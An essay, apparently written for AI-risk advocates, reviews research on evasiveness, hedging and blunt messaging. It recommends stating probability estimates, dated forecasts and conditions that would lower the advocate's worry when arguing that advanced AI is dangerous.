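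The communication researcher David Clementson found that dodging a question could cost a politician trust. According to Fradera (2017), Clementson's study *Politicians* showed 200 students and 200 other Americans (average age 57) videos of a reporter interviewing a fictitious politician. Both groups trusted the politician less if he changed the subject or said "no comment" in reply to one question. His change of subject may have been easier to spot than the one in the mock debate.

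People also make this accusation when it isn't deserved. Clementson counted 51 accusations of dodging in American presidential debates from 1996 to 2012. Scientific American reported that the accused candidate had gone off topic in only a third of these cases and had at least mentioned the topic in all of them. In Ohio State News' *No, presidential candidates don't usually dodge tough questions*, Clementson says so many Americans think otherwise because people tend to believe what members of their own side tell them.

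Audiences are bad at judging accusations of evasion. *When a journalist and politician engage in deception detection* (Clementson and Zhao, 2023) found that voters seemed unable to tell whether a journalist's accusation against a politician was accurate, and judged by the politician's manner instead. Denying the charge may not help much. In *The power of political journalists as deception detectors* (Clementson and Xie, 2021), an experiment with 259 voters, a politician's refutation of a false accusation generally made no difference.

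People may not even become suspicious until someone brings up deception. Clementson and Xie (2022), in *Are presidential candidates impervious to deception detection?*, had 294 voters watch an interview with a presidential candidate who was either honest or deceptive. Most didn't mention deception when they listed their thoughts, but the voters reported distrust on rating scales about deception. Surveying people about whether a message about AI sounds evasive could therefore create some of the suspicion the survey is meant to measure.

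If these results apply to arguments about AI, an advocate may avoid the capability question without consequence until a critic points it out, and may then find it hard to recover. This is a practical reason to answer the question early, in addition to the fact that the skeptic asked it.

### When does hedging hurt?

Listeners may hear both hedges and conditionals as attempts to avoid commitment. A hedge such as "I suspect AI will be dangerous" is a weak claim about AI, but a conditional such as "if AI can do this, it will be dangerous" can be a strong claim about what follows from a capability.

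*We might be wrong* (Collins and Hahn, 2019) tested whether hedging protects a speaker who says something implausible. Participants rated the reliability of people such as a clinical nurse specialist from 0 to 10. They then read an unlikely claim from that person, for example that Valium is one of the best remedies for a severe cough, and rated them again. The ratings fell by about the same amount whether or not the claim began with "I suspect" or "I might be wrong, but I think".

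The participants understood the hedges, since they rated hedged claims at about 5 out of 10 for strength and unhedged claims at about 8. Across the first four experiments, the data were about six times more likely if hedging did not protect the speaker's reputation than if it did. Two further experiments also found no clear protection. Hedging did not clearly make the damage worse either.

Some kinds of hedge are more persuasive than others. Knowledge at Wharton's *Can hedging make you a better communicator* describes seven studies by Demi Oba, Reihane Boghrati and Jonah Berger. Hedges that suggest a high likelihood, such as "likely", were more persuasive than "might" or "could", and personal hedges, such as "in my opinion", were more persuasive than impersonal ones. Both the high-likelihood and the personal hedges made the speaker sound more confident. The advantage of personal hedges was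 smaller when the speaker was a brand, which might also apply to a campaign group.

Where a hedge appears also matters. Amanda Durik and colleagues found in 2008 that informal hedges weakened an argument when attached to the data, but that hedging the interpretation did little harm.

An advocate might therefore state METR's measurements without qualification and hedge only their implications, as in "I think this will probably continue for at least two years." Berger also recommends spelling out the uncertainty. A colleague could say that an idea could work if three named things happen first, instead of saying that it "might not work". Berger offers this conditional, with its specific antecedent, as advice and not as a separate experimental result.

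### The case for saying it bluntly

MIRI rejects any softening. Soares argues that listeners take their cue from the speaker, so people who seem ashamed of their fears about AI invite others to dismiss those fears. MIRI's *The Problem* states without softening that human extinction is "the default outcome" if governments don't halt development. This claim is also conditional, but the condition concerns what governments do, and the claim leaves no doubt about what AI will be able to do.

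Soares's main example is SB 1047, a California bill that would more or less have required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised its drafters to say openly that AI threatened extinction. After the governor vetoed the bill, one of the drafters concluded that it had been slightly too controversial, while Soares concluded that it had been too timid. He thought politicians had treated it as ordinary regulation of an ordinary industry because someone who expected everyone to die would hardly ask for an annual report, and people can tell when a request is "fishy". He admits that what happened fits both explanations.

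His other evidence is the response to his book. Of about seven national security professionals he and Yudkowsky approached, five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. But most of the elected officials and people working in AI they asked declined to comment, and few of the celebrities they emailed without an introduction replied. This shows that blunt warnings don't repel everyone, but not that they work better than softer ones, because nobody gave similar readers a softer version. Soares also doesn't say whether any of the readers who praised the book had doubted AI's capabilities.

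There is also evidence against bluntness. When Trippenbach and colleagues asked Americans which messages would make them act, existential risk came last. Giving a blunt forecast to someone who doubts AI's capabilities also reopens the argument about those capabilities.

Collins and Hahn's results give Soares some unexpected support. If a listener finds dangerous AI as absurd as Valium for a cough, saying "I might be wrong" won't restore the speaker's credibility, so softening the claim for that purpose gains nothing. But in earlier experiments that Collins and Hahn describe, people who made a plausible claim gained credibility. This suggests that a conditional could help because, unlike a hedge, it can replace a claim the skeptic finds absurd with one they find plausible.

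Bluntness also has to match what the speaker believes. Someone who puts the risk at 5 percent but says that AI will kill everyone is misleading people, just as the guests at Soares's dinner were. That person could bluntly say, "I think there is a 5 percent chance."

### Three remedies

An advocate can best avoid sounding evasive by stating their unconditional estimate alongside the conditional argument. They might say, "I think there is a 30 percent chance that AI will outperform human experts at nearly everything by 2036. If it does, I think there is a 20 percent chance that people lose control of it. That makes 6 percent, before counting other dangers." This answers the complaint that the advocate is hiding their beliefs, and lets the skeptic judge whether the proposed policy fits the size of the risk.

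Some indirect evidence supports giving an estimate. The experiments on official statistics found that giving a numerical range reduces trust only slightly. O'Keefe found that stating a conclusion openly helps slightly, although *Variations of standpoint explicitness in advertising* (2010) notes an exception for advertising, where everyone knows the conclusion is "buy this". None of this research tested whether an estimate makes a warning about AI sound less evasive. A skeptic who finds 6 percent ridiculous may also trust the advocate less for saying it.

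Adding a date partly answers the complaint that nothing could prove the claim wrong, but the date has to be specific enough to matter. AI Futures Project expected AI to begin improving itself recursively "in the next 2 - 10 years", a range so wide that nobody could call it wrong for a decade. Two dates work better than one, because time passing without the capability then counts against the advocate's claim. Suppose an advocate gives a capability a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2030 and an 80 percent chance by 2036. If it hasn't arrived by the end of 2030, and nothing else has changed, the chance that it arrives by 2036 must fall to 60 percent, because only 30 of the remaining 50 percentage points lie between the two dates.

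The case for giving dates rests on this logic, not on evidence that dates persuade people. In Menon and Zhang's experiment on jobs, earlier or later dates made little difference to people's views. A skeptic might also take a dated forecast more seriously partly because a missed date may damage the advocate's reputation, however carefully they hedged it.

The remaining remedy is for advocates to say what would make them less worried. This addresses the link between capability and catastrophe, which a date can't. For example, an advocate could promise to halve their estimate of the risk if three successive generations of more capable models passed deception tests designed by people who expected the models to fail. The advocate should also say how much the improvement in chatbots' behaviour since GPT-1 has already lowered that estimate. Without such a statement, Barnett and colleagues' complaint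 still applies, though there seems to be no experiment on whether making one increases a speaker's credibility.

None of the three framings is much use with someone who hears every warning as an advertisement, and a precise probability of disaster may sound to them like another one. With that person, it makes more sense to talk about who is building these systems and who could stop them.
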